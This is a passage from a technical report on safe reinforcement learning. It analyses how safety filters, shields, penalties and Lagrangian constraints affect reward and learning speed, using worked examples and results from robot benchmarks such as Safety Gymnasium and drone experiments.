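The perfect filter is the hardest assumption to meet, because it requires knowing the largest safe set and every possible outcome of every action. The assumption that learning converges may also fail. Convergence proofs require conditions such as trying every action in every state often enough, and these conditions must still hold under the filter. Oh and colleagues cite proofs for tabular Q-learning and for certain methods that learn a policy and a value function together. Learners built on large neural networks generally have no such proof and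 may settle on a poor policy.

### A smaller safe set

The same argument shows how much reward a conservative filter costs in the long run. This extension is the report's own and not part of the theorem. Let C be a safe set smaller than the largest one. Suppose the filter passes every action that is certain to keep the agent in C, and replaces every other action with one that does. If we put the actions that stay in C in place of the safe actions, the proof works as before. The highest return under the filter is then V_C(s), the most that any policy can earn from s without ever leaving C. All such policies are safe, so V_C(s) can't exceed V(s), and

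V(s) − V_C(s)

is a permanent loss. Further training can't reduce it while the filter stays the same.

The closest published result is in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* by Markgraf, Sawant et al. (2025), which covers filters that select the nearest safe action. They prove that the best return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The proof holds for a given set of permitted actions, which need not be the largest, and they note that engineers commonly use simplified sets that fit inside the true one. Oh et al. object that results of this kind don't establish the best return for the original safety problem, because they don't identify the largest safe set. Such results therefore don't determine the difference V − V_C.

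In the three-route example, the largest safe set contains the middle and the long route. The filter's set C contains only the long one, because the map doesn't show the fence. From the depot, V is 8 and V_C is 5. Training can raise the robot's average from 4.5 to 5, but it can't reach 8 until someone corrects the map. Even then, the robot has to learn the middle route before it earns more.

The loss depends on where the robot starts and where it has to go. The loss may be zero for a customer who lives on the long route. If the robot is put down beside the parked cars, it is outside C, and the argument doesn't apply until the robot is back inside C.

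A smaller set matters only if the best safe policy would leave it, and because of discounting, it matters most if that happens early. Let T be the number of steps before the best safe policy first takes an action that the filter blocks. An agent can copy that policy until then and take any permitted actions afterwards, so

V(s) − V_C(s) ≤ E[γᵀ] × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) / (1 − γ).

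With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 100 in total. If the best safe policy would leave C after 10 steps, the loss could be as high as 90. If it would leave after 500 steps, the loss is at most about 0.7, and if it never leaves, the loss is zero.

The argument also covers filters that restrict movement inside the set, as long as the actions they permit depend only on the current state. For example, under the barrier filter with c = 1, the robot cannot reach the 0.1 m mark in less than 4.91 seconds however long it trains, although the best safe policy needs only 1.98 seconds.

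Enlarging C cannot lower the highest return, because every policy that stays in the smaller set also stays in the larger one. This supports Oh and colleagues' advice to train and run a policy with the most permissive safe filter available.

### A car, a goal and a circle

Oh and colleagues tested filtered learning on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robots that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present in *Safety-Gymnasium*. The robot they used, called Car, has two separately driven wheels and a free-rolling third wheel at the back. It starts each episode at a random place in a square area enclosed by a wall.

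In the *Goal* task, the car drives to a fixed target and has to avoid four fixed pillars. It earns reward for every step that brings it closer, and a bonus when it arrives. In the *Circle* task, the car earns more reward the closer it stays to a circle on the floor and the faster it drives along that circle. Crossing the wall or hitting a pillar is a violation.

The car's observations consist of 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact computation of the largest safe set doesn't scale beyond six continuous dimensions, so they trained neural networks instead. One network is a fallback policy that tries to keep the car safe, and another estimates how safe each state is. They used these networks to build two filters:

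- The value-based filter permits an action if the estimated safety is high enough.
- The rollout-based filter is a predictive filter that uses the fallback policy as its backup plan. It permits an action if the car then comes safely to a near stop within 100 simulated steps. A parked car in these tasks stays safe, so this test gives a real guarantee if the simulation is accurate.

Both filters use the fallback policy whenever they reject an action.

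The filtered agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC). One comparison agent used SAC without a filter, and its episodes ended at the first violation. The other used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which works with a cost budget. Each method had five runs with different random seeds, each lasting 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. Returns and violations appear as curves in the paper, so the table gives rankings instead of numbers.

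| Method | Return in Goal | Return in Circle | Violations while training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | about the same as the other SAC agents | highest | none in either task |
| SAC, value-based filter | about the same as the other SAC agents | similar to unfiltered SAC | some, but fewer than either unfiltered method |
| SAC, no filter | about the same as the filtered agents | lower than with the rollout-based filter | second most in Goal, most in Circle |
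| CPO | much lower | hardly any | most in Goal, second most in Circle |

CPO needed far more steps than the others. When the researchers trained it to convergence, its return in Goal matched that of the SAC agents. In Circle, it rose to about the level of the value-based filter and unfiltered SAC but stayed below the rollout-based filter. CPO's low scores at the common step count therefore reflect slow learning in Goal and at least partly in Circle. The paper describes model capacity as identical for all methods, but its appendix lists two layers of 64 units for CPO and two of 256 for SAC. The fairest comparison is between SAC with and without a filter.

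The training budgets and violation counts cover only training on the task, not the earlier work of building the filter. The fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, 20 times the budget for Goal. A designer can reuse the filter for other tasks if the robot and the forbidden states stay the same.

### How far the evidence reaches

The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, but nobody knows how much reward that policy would earn in these tasks. The experiments instead compare it with an unfiltered learner, which earned less than it could have in Circle. An unfiltered agent can take every action that a filter allows, so the best unfiltered policy earns at least as much as the best filtered one. If the filtered car earned more, the unfiltered car had either settled on a worse policy or still lost reward to episodes that ended early.

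Ji and colleagues found a more striking case in their own version of Circle. A car trained with CPO earned 1.67 times as much reward as one trained with PPO and no constraint, although a constraint cannot raise the highest achievable reward. Matching or beating an unconstrained learner is therefore weak evidence that safety does not reduce the achievable reward. The results of Oh and colleagues fit their theorem, but they would also fit if blocking actions moderately reduced reward and better learning under the filter happened to make up the loss.

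Neither filter is the perfect filter in the theorem. The rollout-based filter treats a state as safe only if the learned fallback policy can stop the car from there within 100 steps. These states may form a smaller set than the largest safe set, so the extension to smaller sets describes this filter better. The value-based filter permitted some unsafe actions, since violations still occurred, and it may have blocked safe actions in other states.

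The researchers also tuned the value-based filter to each task by trying several safety thresholds and keeping the one with the highest return and fewest violations, which was 0.4 in Goal and 0.1 in Circle. The rejected thresholds could show how quickly the return falls as the filter becomes stricter, but the paper reports only the chosen ones.

Both tasks also make it fairly easy to earn reward safely. In this version of Circle, the whole circle lies inside the wall, so the car can collect reward without crossing the limit. In Goal, Oh and colleagues point out that the shortest path often avoids the obstacles. If the best safe policy rarely goes near the edge of the safe set, even a rather conservative filter reduces reward only slightly.

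The standard tasks of Ji and colleagues look harder in this respect. In their Circle task, the boundary cuts off part of the circle, so the best safe path runs straight along the boundary for part of the way. A filter that keeps the car a little too far from the boundary would lower its reward on every lap. In their Goal task, a new target appears at a random place each time the car reaches one, so the car passes the obstacles repeatedly. Oh and colleagues tested one robot on two tasks in which nothing else moved. Moving obstacles would be a further test, because the filter would have to allow for where they might go.

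### Why safety can still cost reward

Oh and colleagues prove that the best filtered policy performs as well as the best safe policy, and they call it a misconception that enforcing safety inevitably limits performance. Their theorem covers only this comparison, so an agent can still earn much less reward than it would with no safety requirement.

The speed tasks in Safety Gymnasium show how large that difference can be. A simulated robot earns more reward the faster it moves, but violates the requirement if it exceeds a speed limit. Ji and colleagues report that, compared with ordinary PPO, a constrained version called PPO-Lagrangian reduced violation costs by 98% and reward by 45%. Part of that loss may come from imperfect learning, but even with a perfect filter, the robot would lose the reward it earns by exceeding the limit.

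Other reports of lost reward concern filters that are far from perfect, such as the fixed shield that Feng and colleagues tested on a train. The train regained most of the reward it had lost on irregular slopes once the shield used tighter bounds, which agrees with the theorem.

The theorem also applies only in the limit of learning. Two agents with the same highest achievable return can still get very different returns after 100,000 steps if one learns more slowly from the filter's corrections. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work.

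## A pendulum, a quadrotor and a drone: what the learner is told when an action is blocked

How quickly an agent learns under a filter depends partly on what goes into its learning update when the filter changes an action. The reward then comes from the filter's action, not the one the agent proposed. Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter leaves the highest achievable return unchanged, but a learner that credits the reward to the wrong action may reach that return slowly or never.

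### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts filters by how they change actions. Masking, which is what a pre-shield does, removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Replacement and projection act after the choice. A replacement filter substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposed one, such as a random safe action or a fixed fail-safe action. A projection filter substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one, as the barrier filters for robots and cars do.

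Suppose a robot near a wall chooses a speed between −1 and 1 m/s, and every speed above 0.2 m/s is unsafe. Early in training it proposes all speeds equally often, so 40% of its proposals are unsafe.

| Method | Result of an unsafe proposal | Speeds the robot actually drives |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.2 m/s | exactly 0.2 m/s in 40% of steps |
| Fixed replacement | −1 m/s, away from the wall | exactly −1 m/s in 40% of steps |
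| Random replacement | any safe speed | all safe speeds equally often |
| Masking | cannot occur | all safe speeds equally often |

Projection therefore gives the learner much more data about one speed at the edge of the safe range than about the rest of the range. Krasowski and colleagues also found that an action at the edge often leaves few safe actions for the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row can quickly leave the agent almost no choice. They found, too, that small rounding errors can leave the filter's optimisation problem without a solution.

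Masking is easy when the agent has a short list of actions, but no efficient general method exists for continuous ones. Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the full range of actions proportionally, which works only if the permitted range has the same centre as the full range. In the example, the largest such range runs from −0.2 to 0.2 m/s. The robot could then no longer back away from the wall faster than 0.2 m/s, although doing so is safe. Here the masking method blocks safe actions even if the filter enforces the largest safe set.

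### Which action gets the credit

After each step, the learner stores the state, an action, the reward and the next state. The reward and next state come from what really happened, but the designer can choose which action to store with them. Krasowski and colleagues compare four records:

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | proposed | as received |
| Proposal with penalty | proposed | lower if the filter intervened |
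| Executed action | executed | as received |
| Both | each in its own record | lower for the blocked proposal only |

Q-learning estimates the value of every action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose a robot estimates that driving at 1 m/s is worth 10, at 0.2 m/s worth 3 and at −0.5 m/s worth 5. It proposes 1 m/s, and the filter projects this to the nearest safe action, 0.2 m/s. The robot earns 3, although −0.5 m/s was also safe and had a higher estimated value.

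If the learner stores the executed action, its estimate for 0.2 m/s stays at 3. Its estimate for 1 m/s stays at 10 because no record contains that speed, so the robot keeps proposing it. The error also spreads to earlier states, because Q-learning values a state by the highest estimate among its actions. If the learner stores the proposal instead, its estimate for 1 m/s falls to 3, and the robot switches to −0.5 m/s. Masking also avoids the error, by taking the highest estimate among permitted actions only.

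Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, conclude that projection generally disrupts Q-learning but that a simple alternative solves the problem. According to Krasowski and colleagues, this analysis implies that Q-learning needs no change as long as it stores the proposed action.

Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In the simplest version, each update is proportional to

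return × ∇ log p(stored action),

where p is the probability the policy gives that action and ∇ is the direction in which the policy's parameters raise the logarithm most steeply. Suppose the agent proposes left 10% of the time and right 90% of the time, and the filter turns every right into left. The return is −5 in either case, so no change of policy can help, and the average update should be zero. With stored proposals it is zero, because the pushes on the two probabilities cancel. With stored executed actions, every update lowers the probability of left. The agent then proposes the blocked action even more often.

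Practical algorithms first subtract an expected return, which reduces this error but doesn't always remove it. Gros and colleagues show that simple corrections can keep policy gradients unbiased under projection.

PPO also assumes that its data come from its current policy, but that policy may hardly ever choose the executed action. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose, so storing the executed action should harm them less.

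Storing proposals also has a drawback. It teaches the robot that every speed above 0.2 m/s leads to the same result. Changing a proposal from 0.9 to 0.8 m/s then makes no difference to the reward, so a learner that improves by small steps has nothing to steer it back towards the safe speeds. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction solves this by making proposals closer to the limit more rewarding. But exploration adds random variation to the proposals, so a robot that aims for the limit will often exceed it and incur the penalty. A large penalty can therefore keep the robot further below the limit than safety requires.

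### The pendulum and the quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues tested these choices on two simulated balancing tasks. In one, a motor keeps a pendulum upright. In the other, a quadrotor that can move only in a vertical plane hovers at a fixed point while small random disturbances push it. All methods used the same safe set, so differences in their results come from how the filter changed actions and what the learner stored.

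The team used five learners: PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, and the off-policy algorithms TD3 and SAC (continuous) and DQN (discrete). They trained each combination ten times with different random seeds, in runs of 60,000 steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the quadrotor. The table gives the average quadrotor score over 30 test episodes after training, with the share of steps in which the filter intervened in brackets. Scores closer to zero are better. Replacement here means a random safe action.

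| Learner | Replacement, proposal stored | Replacement, with penalty | Replacement, executed action stored | Projection, proposal stored | Projection, with penalty | Projection, executed action stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) | −0.44 (68%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.44 (74%) |
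| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.21 (28%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.07 (1%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.19 (49%) |

The pattern fits the theory. Storing the executed action made PPO worse in all four comparisons, and the filter then intervened in most steps. The off-policy learners were hardly affected, and did slightly better under projection.

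The published standard deviations are calculated across the 30 test episodes, not the ten seeds, so they can't show how much a result depends on the random seed. Even by that measure, few differences are clear, meaning larger than the two standard deviations combined. By this standard, storing the executed action clearly harmed discrete PPO under replacement and continuous PPO under projection. It also clearly harmed performance on the pendulum, where continuous PPO under projection scored −1.14 instead of −0.06. Most other combinations on the pendulum scored between −0.06 and −0.15.

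Replacement beat projection for four of the five learners when they stored proposals, but the gap passes the test only for SAC. Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement partly because it is easier to build. They also report that a penalty for corrections gave the highest reward during training. In the test episodes, none of the penalty's effects on the scores in the table passes the test. Its effect on interventions is clearer in some rows, such as discrete PPO under projection, where the intervention rate fell from 46% to 2%.

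On the quadrotor, TD3 scored −0.16 with continuous masking, about as well as with replacement, while continuous PPO scored only −0.43.

It is hard to tell how much the filters reduced reward here. Without a filter, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC scored between −0.86 and −0.90 in the tests, with violation rates of 94% to 96%. But unfiltered TD3 had learned faster than the other unfiltered agents during training, so its test score of −0.90 is surprising and makes a doubtful benchmark. Discrete PPO is a better benchmark. Without a filter, it committed no violations in the tests and scored −0.11, the same as with replacement and a penalty, so at least for that learner, the filter did not measurably reduce reward.

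### Penalties for blocked moves in *Snake*

A penalty for blocked proposals might also teach an agent to be safe on its own. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this in the two-player *Snake* game from their earlier work, this time with a deep Q-learning agent that received the whole map as input. An "informed" version of the shield also gave the learner an update of −100 for each move it blocked.

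They compared four ways of training, each for 270,000 steps: with no shield, with an ordinary shield that blocked every move with a risk above 1%, with an informed shield that used a risk threshold of 0.01, and with an informed shield that used a threshold of 0.5. One agent earned most of its reward from apples. Another also earned 100 points for any win, including a win by cutting off the other snake, which requires getting close to it.

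During training, all the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one. For the apple-eating agent, a threshold of 0.5 gave slightly more reward than 0.01. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight collision risk, which gave the opponent time to finish first. For a player who accepts such risks, this blocking loses a small amount of reward.

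After training, each version of the more aggressive agent played 1,000 games with a shield at a threshold of 0.01 and 1,000 without one.

| Training | Wins, shield on | Wins, shield off | Average reward, shield on | Average reward, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 | 96.0 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary shield, 0.01 | 906 | 698 | 93.3 | 39.1 |
| Informed shield, 0.01 | 919 | 776 | 97.5 | 60.3 |
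| Informed shield, 0.5 | 925 | 741 | 96.9 | 45.1 |

With the shield on, the four agents did about equally well, and the largest gap, 19 wins in 1,000, could easily be chance. With the shield off, the agent that had trained without one was clearly the best. Negative updates helped the others, but they still did worse. The rewards subtract 100 points for each lost game, so wins are the cleaner comparison.

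Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the negative update comes too early. The penalized move could lead to a collision several steps later, so the agent may not connect the penalty with the collision. The size of the update may also be a problem. It is 100 points, the same as the penalty for losing a game, so at a threshold of 0.01 a move with a 2% risk gets the same negative update as a move that is certain to lose. The agent learns that both moves are bad but not that one is 50 times as dangerous, which an unshielded agent learns by losing games.

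An agent can also do well under a shield it never trained with. Adding the shield after training raised the unshielded agent's wins from 870 to 913, about as many as the other agents won. This agent had already learned to avoid most collisions, so the shield probably had little to correct. When the shield blocked a corridor, the agent could still take the best remaining one.

### A drone that fights its filter

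Adding a filter after training works less well when the agent keeps trying to cross a limit. Suppose a drone has learned a path that goes slightly outside the permitted area. Each time its controller steers outwards, the filter pushes it back, which causes chattering, as with the braking car.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured the effect on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, using a predictive filter and PPO. In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. It earned up to 1 point per step for staying close to the path, for a maximum of 250. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so no safe policy could follow the path exactly.

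One group of agents trained without the filter, some of them with a penalty for each violation. The other group trained with the filter correcting their actions. These agents lost reward in proportion to the square of each correction, and started every episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The table gives returns excluding penalties, averaged over five seeds and 100 starting points. Input change measures how abruptly the motor commands varied in the tests with the filter, so a high value indicates chattering.

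| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input change | Steps with violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
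| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The agent trained with neither filter nor penalty lost 22 points when the filter was added. Training with the filter recovered about 14 of them and cut the input change by more than half. The remaining 8-point loss could come from the safety requirement, a conservative filter or imperfect learning. The differences in return are smaller than the spread, which combines variation between seeds and between starting points.

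The correction weight has to be moderate. At 100, the drone flew most smoothly but earned about 12 points less than at 1, perhaps because the large penalty kept it away from the edge. At 1 or below, the agent depended almost entirely on the filter, and its return collapsed when the researchers removed the filter. At 10, the average return did not collapse without the filter, but the results varied widely and the drone still violated the limits.

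The team also had a real drone fly a horizontal figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, for a maximum of 375 points. Each agent trained in simulation, then flew five times with the filter. The agent trained with neither filter nor penalty earned 263.5 ± 7.7 points. The one trained with the filter and a correction weight of 1 earned 316.1 ± 1.4, a gain of 20%, which is far larger than the spread between flights. But an agent trained without the filter and with a violation penalty of 1 earned nearly as many points, 311.7 ± 4.4, with a lower input change (144 instead of 200). So most of the loss on the real drone came from training an agent without anything to discourage violations, and an ordinary penalty was enough to avoid it.

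Another remedy is to change the filter instead of the agent. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a filter that considers the agent's next two proposed actions together instead of only the current one. They found that this reduced chattering for every agent and added little computation.

### When a filter speeds up learning and when it slows it down

Without a filter, the simulated drone spent more than 80% of its training steps outside the limits. Most of that experience is useless to an agent that will always fly with a filter, and training with the filter replaces it with practice in states the agent will visit. The fastest agent trained with the filter reached 80% of its final return seven times sooner than the fastest one trained without it. Part of this gain came from starting only in safe states rather than from filtering actions.

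In another comparison, agents trained with filtering and safe starting states needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass 200 points than an agent trained without any of the changes. But the filter's computations made each step take roughly five times as long, so training took about twice as long on the computer. In the slower, more detailed simulation for the real drone, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step. On a physical robot, where every step takes real time and a crash may break something, the smaller number of steps matters most.

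A filter can also waste exploration. Suppose an agent has 20 actions, of which only braking and turning are safe, and the filter replaces every unsafe action with braking. An agent that explores at random then turns in only one step out of 20. With masking or random replacement, it would turn in half of its steps. If turning is the way to the goal, the agent tries it ten times as often with these methods as with braking, although the filter permits the same actions in each case.

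Hidden failures matter more when the agent will need the information they contain. Krasowski and colleagues point out that unfiltered agents may learn more about the environment by exploring unsafe actions. A car that skids during training may learn something about the road that also helps it drive faster within the limits. An agent that will later run without its filter also has to learn which actions are dangerous and how dangerous they are. The *Snake* agents did not learn this well from penalties for blocked moves, but the agents in the refuelling study learned it from a few real failures as the filter was gradually switched off.

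## Penalty-trained policies: how near the limit they operate and what they gain

Penalty training trades violations against reward, so the resulting agent often operates closer to unsafe states than a filtered agent does. Its higher reward can make it seem that the filter loses too much reward, even when the difference comes entirely from the extra risk.

### A penalty and a budget on the three routes

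The delivery robot can earn 10 on the short route with a 5% risk of collision, 8 on the middle route with no risk, or 5 on the long route with no risk. Suppose it has no filter but receives a penalty of C for each collision. The short route then earns 10 − 0.05C on average, so the robot chooses it over the middle route when C is below 40.

Raising the penalty from just below 40 to just above it therefore cuts the collision rate from 5% to zero. No penalty reliably produces a rate in between. At exactly 40, both routes and every mixture of them are worth 8, so maximizing reward doesn't favor any particular mixture.

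A cost budget can produce an intermediate collision rate. If at most 2% of trips may end in a collision, the robot can take the short route on 40% of its trips, because 0.4 × 5% = 2%. Its average reward is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8.

The best policy under the robot's filter earned only 5, because the map didn't show the fence on the middle route. The difference of 3.8 has two parts:

8.8 − 5 = (8.8 − 8) + (8 − 5) = 0.8 + 3.

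The robot gains the 0.8 by accepting collisions and the 3 by using a safe route that a filter with a correct map would also allow. About four-fifths of the apparent advantage of going without a filter therefore requires no risk. In the refuelling task, by contrast, the unshielded rover led in short episodes because it accepted the risk of an empty tank.

Even the 0.8 doesn't require the robot to give up its shield. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues lets an agent divide up a permitted risk, and *ProSh* (2025) describes another that works with a cost budget. This second shield uses learned estimates of future cost to adjust the policy's action probabilities before the agent samples an action. Errors in these estimates loosen the guarantee by up to γΔ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the error and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 can loosen it by up to about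 0.1, five times the robot's 2% budget.

### Choosing a distance from danger

Often an agent can also choose how much room to leave. Suppose the robot passes a playground, and each metre of clearance costs it 2 points because of the detour. At a clearance of x metres, the collision risk is 0.5 × e^(−10x). A penalty-trained robot minimises

2x + C × 0.5 × e^(−10x),

and the best clearance is x = ln(2.5C)/10.

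| Penalty C | Clearance | Collision risk | Task reward lost to the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.46 m | 0.5% | 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.69 m | 0.05% | 1.38 |
| 4,000 | 0.92 m | 0.005% | 1.84 |

Each tenfold increase in the penalty adds 23 cm of clearance and cuts the risk of hitting someone to a tenth. A robot with a filter that enforces a clearance of 1 m loses 2 points and has a risk of about 0.002%. It loses 1.08 points more than the robot trained with a penalty of 40, but is about 220 times less likely to hit someone. With a penalty of about 8,800, an unfiltered robot would keep the same 1 m and lose the same 2 points. In this example, the reward depends on the clearance, whichever method produces it, so a fair comparison has to be made at the same level of safety.

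### How a Lagrangian learner spends its budget

A designer who has a budget in mind usually doesn't know which penalty fits it. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. Let J_r(π) be the expected reward of policy π, J_c(π) its expected cost and d the budget. The problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

The method combines both quantities in one expression,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

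and the learner looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and the multiplier λ that makes it as small as possible. The multiplier acts as a penalty per unit of cost. After each round of training, the learner updates it with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − d)).

So the penalty rises while the agent exceeds its budget and falls while it stays below.

At the solution, the policy π\* and the multiplier λ\* satisfy a condition called complementary slackness:

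λ\* (J_c(π\*) − d) = 0.

If the budget limits reward, the best policy uses all of it; otherwise, the multiplier is zero. Suppose the best policy left some of a limiting budget unused. The agent could then follow a riskier policy with higher reward on a small share of its trips and earn more while staying within budget, so the original policy would not be the best.

For the robot with a 2% budget, λ\* is 40, the penalty at which the two routes are equally good. Each additional percentage point of budget would raise its reward by 0.4, up to a budget of 5%, at which the robot takes the short route every time. With a budget of 10%, it would leave half unused, and λ\* would be zero.

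The learner may reach this solution only on average. When λ is below 40, the robot takes the short route and exceeds its budget by 3 percentage points, which raises λ. When λ is above 40, it takes the middle route and stays 2 points under budget, which lowers λ. The rises and falls in λ balance if the robot spends 40% of its training on the short route. The collision rate over all of training is then 2%, but the final policy may always take the short route or always take the middle one.

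Experiments with neural networks show the same tendency. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that PPO-Lagrangian always ended up with about as many violations as its threshold allowed in two Safety Gym tasks, one with a car driving to a goal and the other with a simpler robot pressing buttons.

A learner can also use more of its budget and gain little reward. While its cost is below d, the multiplier falls towards zero, and once it gets there the score no longer penalizes further violations. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) compared ten constrained methods at budgets of 0 and 15. On the easier tasks, the larger budget made the agents much less safe without substantially raising their reward. On harder tasks, reward rose modestly.

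### Why heavy penalties can make an agent timid

In the three-route example, a fully trained robot earns 8 under any penalty above 40. A robot that is still learning may earn less. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 120 for each collision and each scrape against a parked car, and the learning robot scrapes a car on 10% of its trips along the middle route.

| Route | Score for a beginner | Score after practice |
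|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 |
| Middle | 8 − 12 = −4 | 8 |
| Long | 5 | 5 |

The beginner's best choice is the long route. If the beginner then stops trying the middle route, it never gets the practice that would make that route worth 8. It ends up with a reward of 5, the same as the conservative filter allowed, although nothing blocked its actions.

A very large penalty can keep even an experienced robot off the middle route. If practice reduces scrapes to one trip in a thousand but no further, the middle route scores 8 − 0.001C, and the long route becomes better once C exceeds 3,000.

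Lagrangian learners have particular trouble when the budget is zero. Costs are never negative, so the agent can't get below its budget and the multiplier λ can never fall. If a robot collides on 10% of its trips during 200 updates with a step size of 10, λ rises by 200 and stays there, even if the robot later learns to drive well. Wagner and colleagues point out that the results then depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value, because a small one permits unsafe behaviour and a large one can keep the agent permanently overcautious.

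Constrained policy optimization (CPO) can become overly conservative even without a multiplier. Each update changes the policy only slightly. If no policy within reach satisfies the cost budget, CPO ignores the reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. Wagner and colleagues construct a small example in which the agent must pass through a state to earn reward, and in that state one action is safe and another may incur a cost. The best safe policy enters the state and picks the safe action. CPO never makes entering more likely, because an agent that enters may still pick the risky action. If the agent initially enters one time in ten, it never earns more than a tenth of what the best safe policy earns.

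Wagner and colleagues propose SB-TRPO as a remedy. It requires each update to achieve only part of the greatest available cost reduction, 75% in their main experiments, and can use the remaining freedom to raise reward. They prove that an idealised version converges to the best zero-cost policy on any finite process that has one.

### From Safety Gym to Safety Gymnasium

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. Its robots drive or walk to goals, press buttons and push boxes while avoiding hazards. Reward and cost are separate, so the return doesn't include the cost. The original experiments allowed an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. An agent could meet this limit with 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or with none in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth.

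The table shows averages over 18 tasks with three seeds each, relative to unconstrained PPO. TRPO is an older algorithm from which PPO developed. Excess cost is the cost above the budget.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |

The two Lagrangian methods came close to the budget and earned a quarter to a third of PPO's return. CPO earned much more but remained far over budget, so its higher return doesn't show that it found better safe policies.

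PPO-Lagrangian lost more return when hazards were denser. It earned 35% of PPO's return on the nine easier tasks and 13% on the nine harder ones. With a four-legged robot, it earned almost no return. Unconstrained agents learned to walk with this robot, and the researchers concluded that the constrained methods struggled to learn safe walking. Much of the loss may therefore come from difficulty in learning rather than from the safety requirement.

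Ji and colleagues later tested more algorithms on Safety Gymnasium, where the relation between reward and risk varied by task. In a goal task with a four-legged robot, the agents that took more risk earned more reward. PPO exceeded the cost limit by 81%. Six of the eight other algorithms kept to the limit and earned 9% to 29% of PPO's reward, while the two that exceeded it earned 34% and 47%.

In a running task with a speed limit, PPO's cost was about 37 times the cost limit. The best of the other algorithms earned 48% of PPO's reward with a cost at 4% of the limit, while one whose cost reached the limit earned 43%. In a box-pushing task, one algorithm stayed within the cost limit and earned 5.3 times as much reward as PPO, so PPO must have learned a poor policy there, as it did in the circle task.

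Wagner and colleagues set the budget to zero, the requirement most shields enforce. They used the hardest navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium and trained each method for 20 million steps with five seeds. The table shows five of the 11 methods on two tasks. A safe episode is one with no violations.

| Method | Return, point robot to goals | Safe episodes | Return, car on a circle | Safe episodes |
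|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 15% | 9.6 | 75% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 47% | 8.7 | 86% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 68% | 7.5 | 99% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 79% | 13 | 81% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 86% | 0.96 | 99% |

On the goal task, these five methods rank in opposite orders for return and safety. CUP, which projects each update back towards the budget, had the highest return but averaged a cost of 110 per episode under a budget of zero. A shielded agent with a return below 7.2 on this task would not necessarily have lost reward because the shield blocked its actions.

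On the circle task, CPO and SB-TRPO both completed 99% of their episodes without a violation, but SB-TRPO earned almost eight times as much reward. Accepting more risk can't explain that difference, so CPO must have missed much better policies that were just as safe. TRPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 13 but had violations in about a fifth of its episodes.

Wagner and colleagues also report a "safe reward", which counts the return of every episode with a violation as zero. This usually lowers an unsafe agent's score, but it can raise the score if the agent's returns are negative. On the goal task, CPO's score rises from −1.5 to −1.3 because some of its episodes with negative returns also contained violations.

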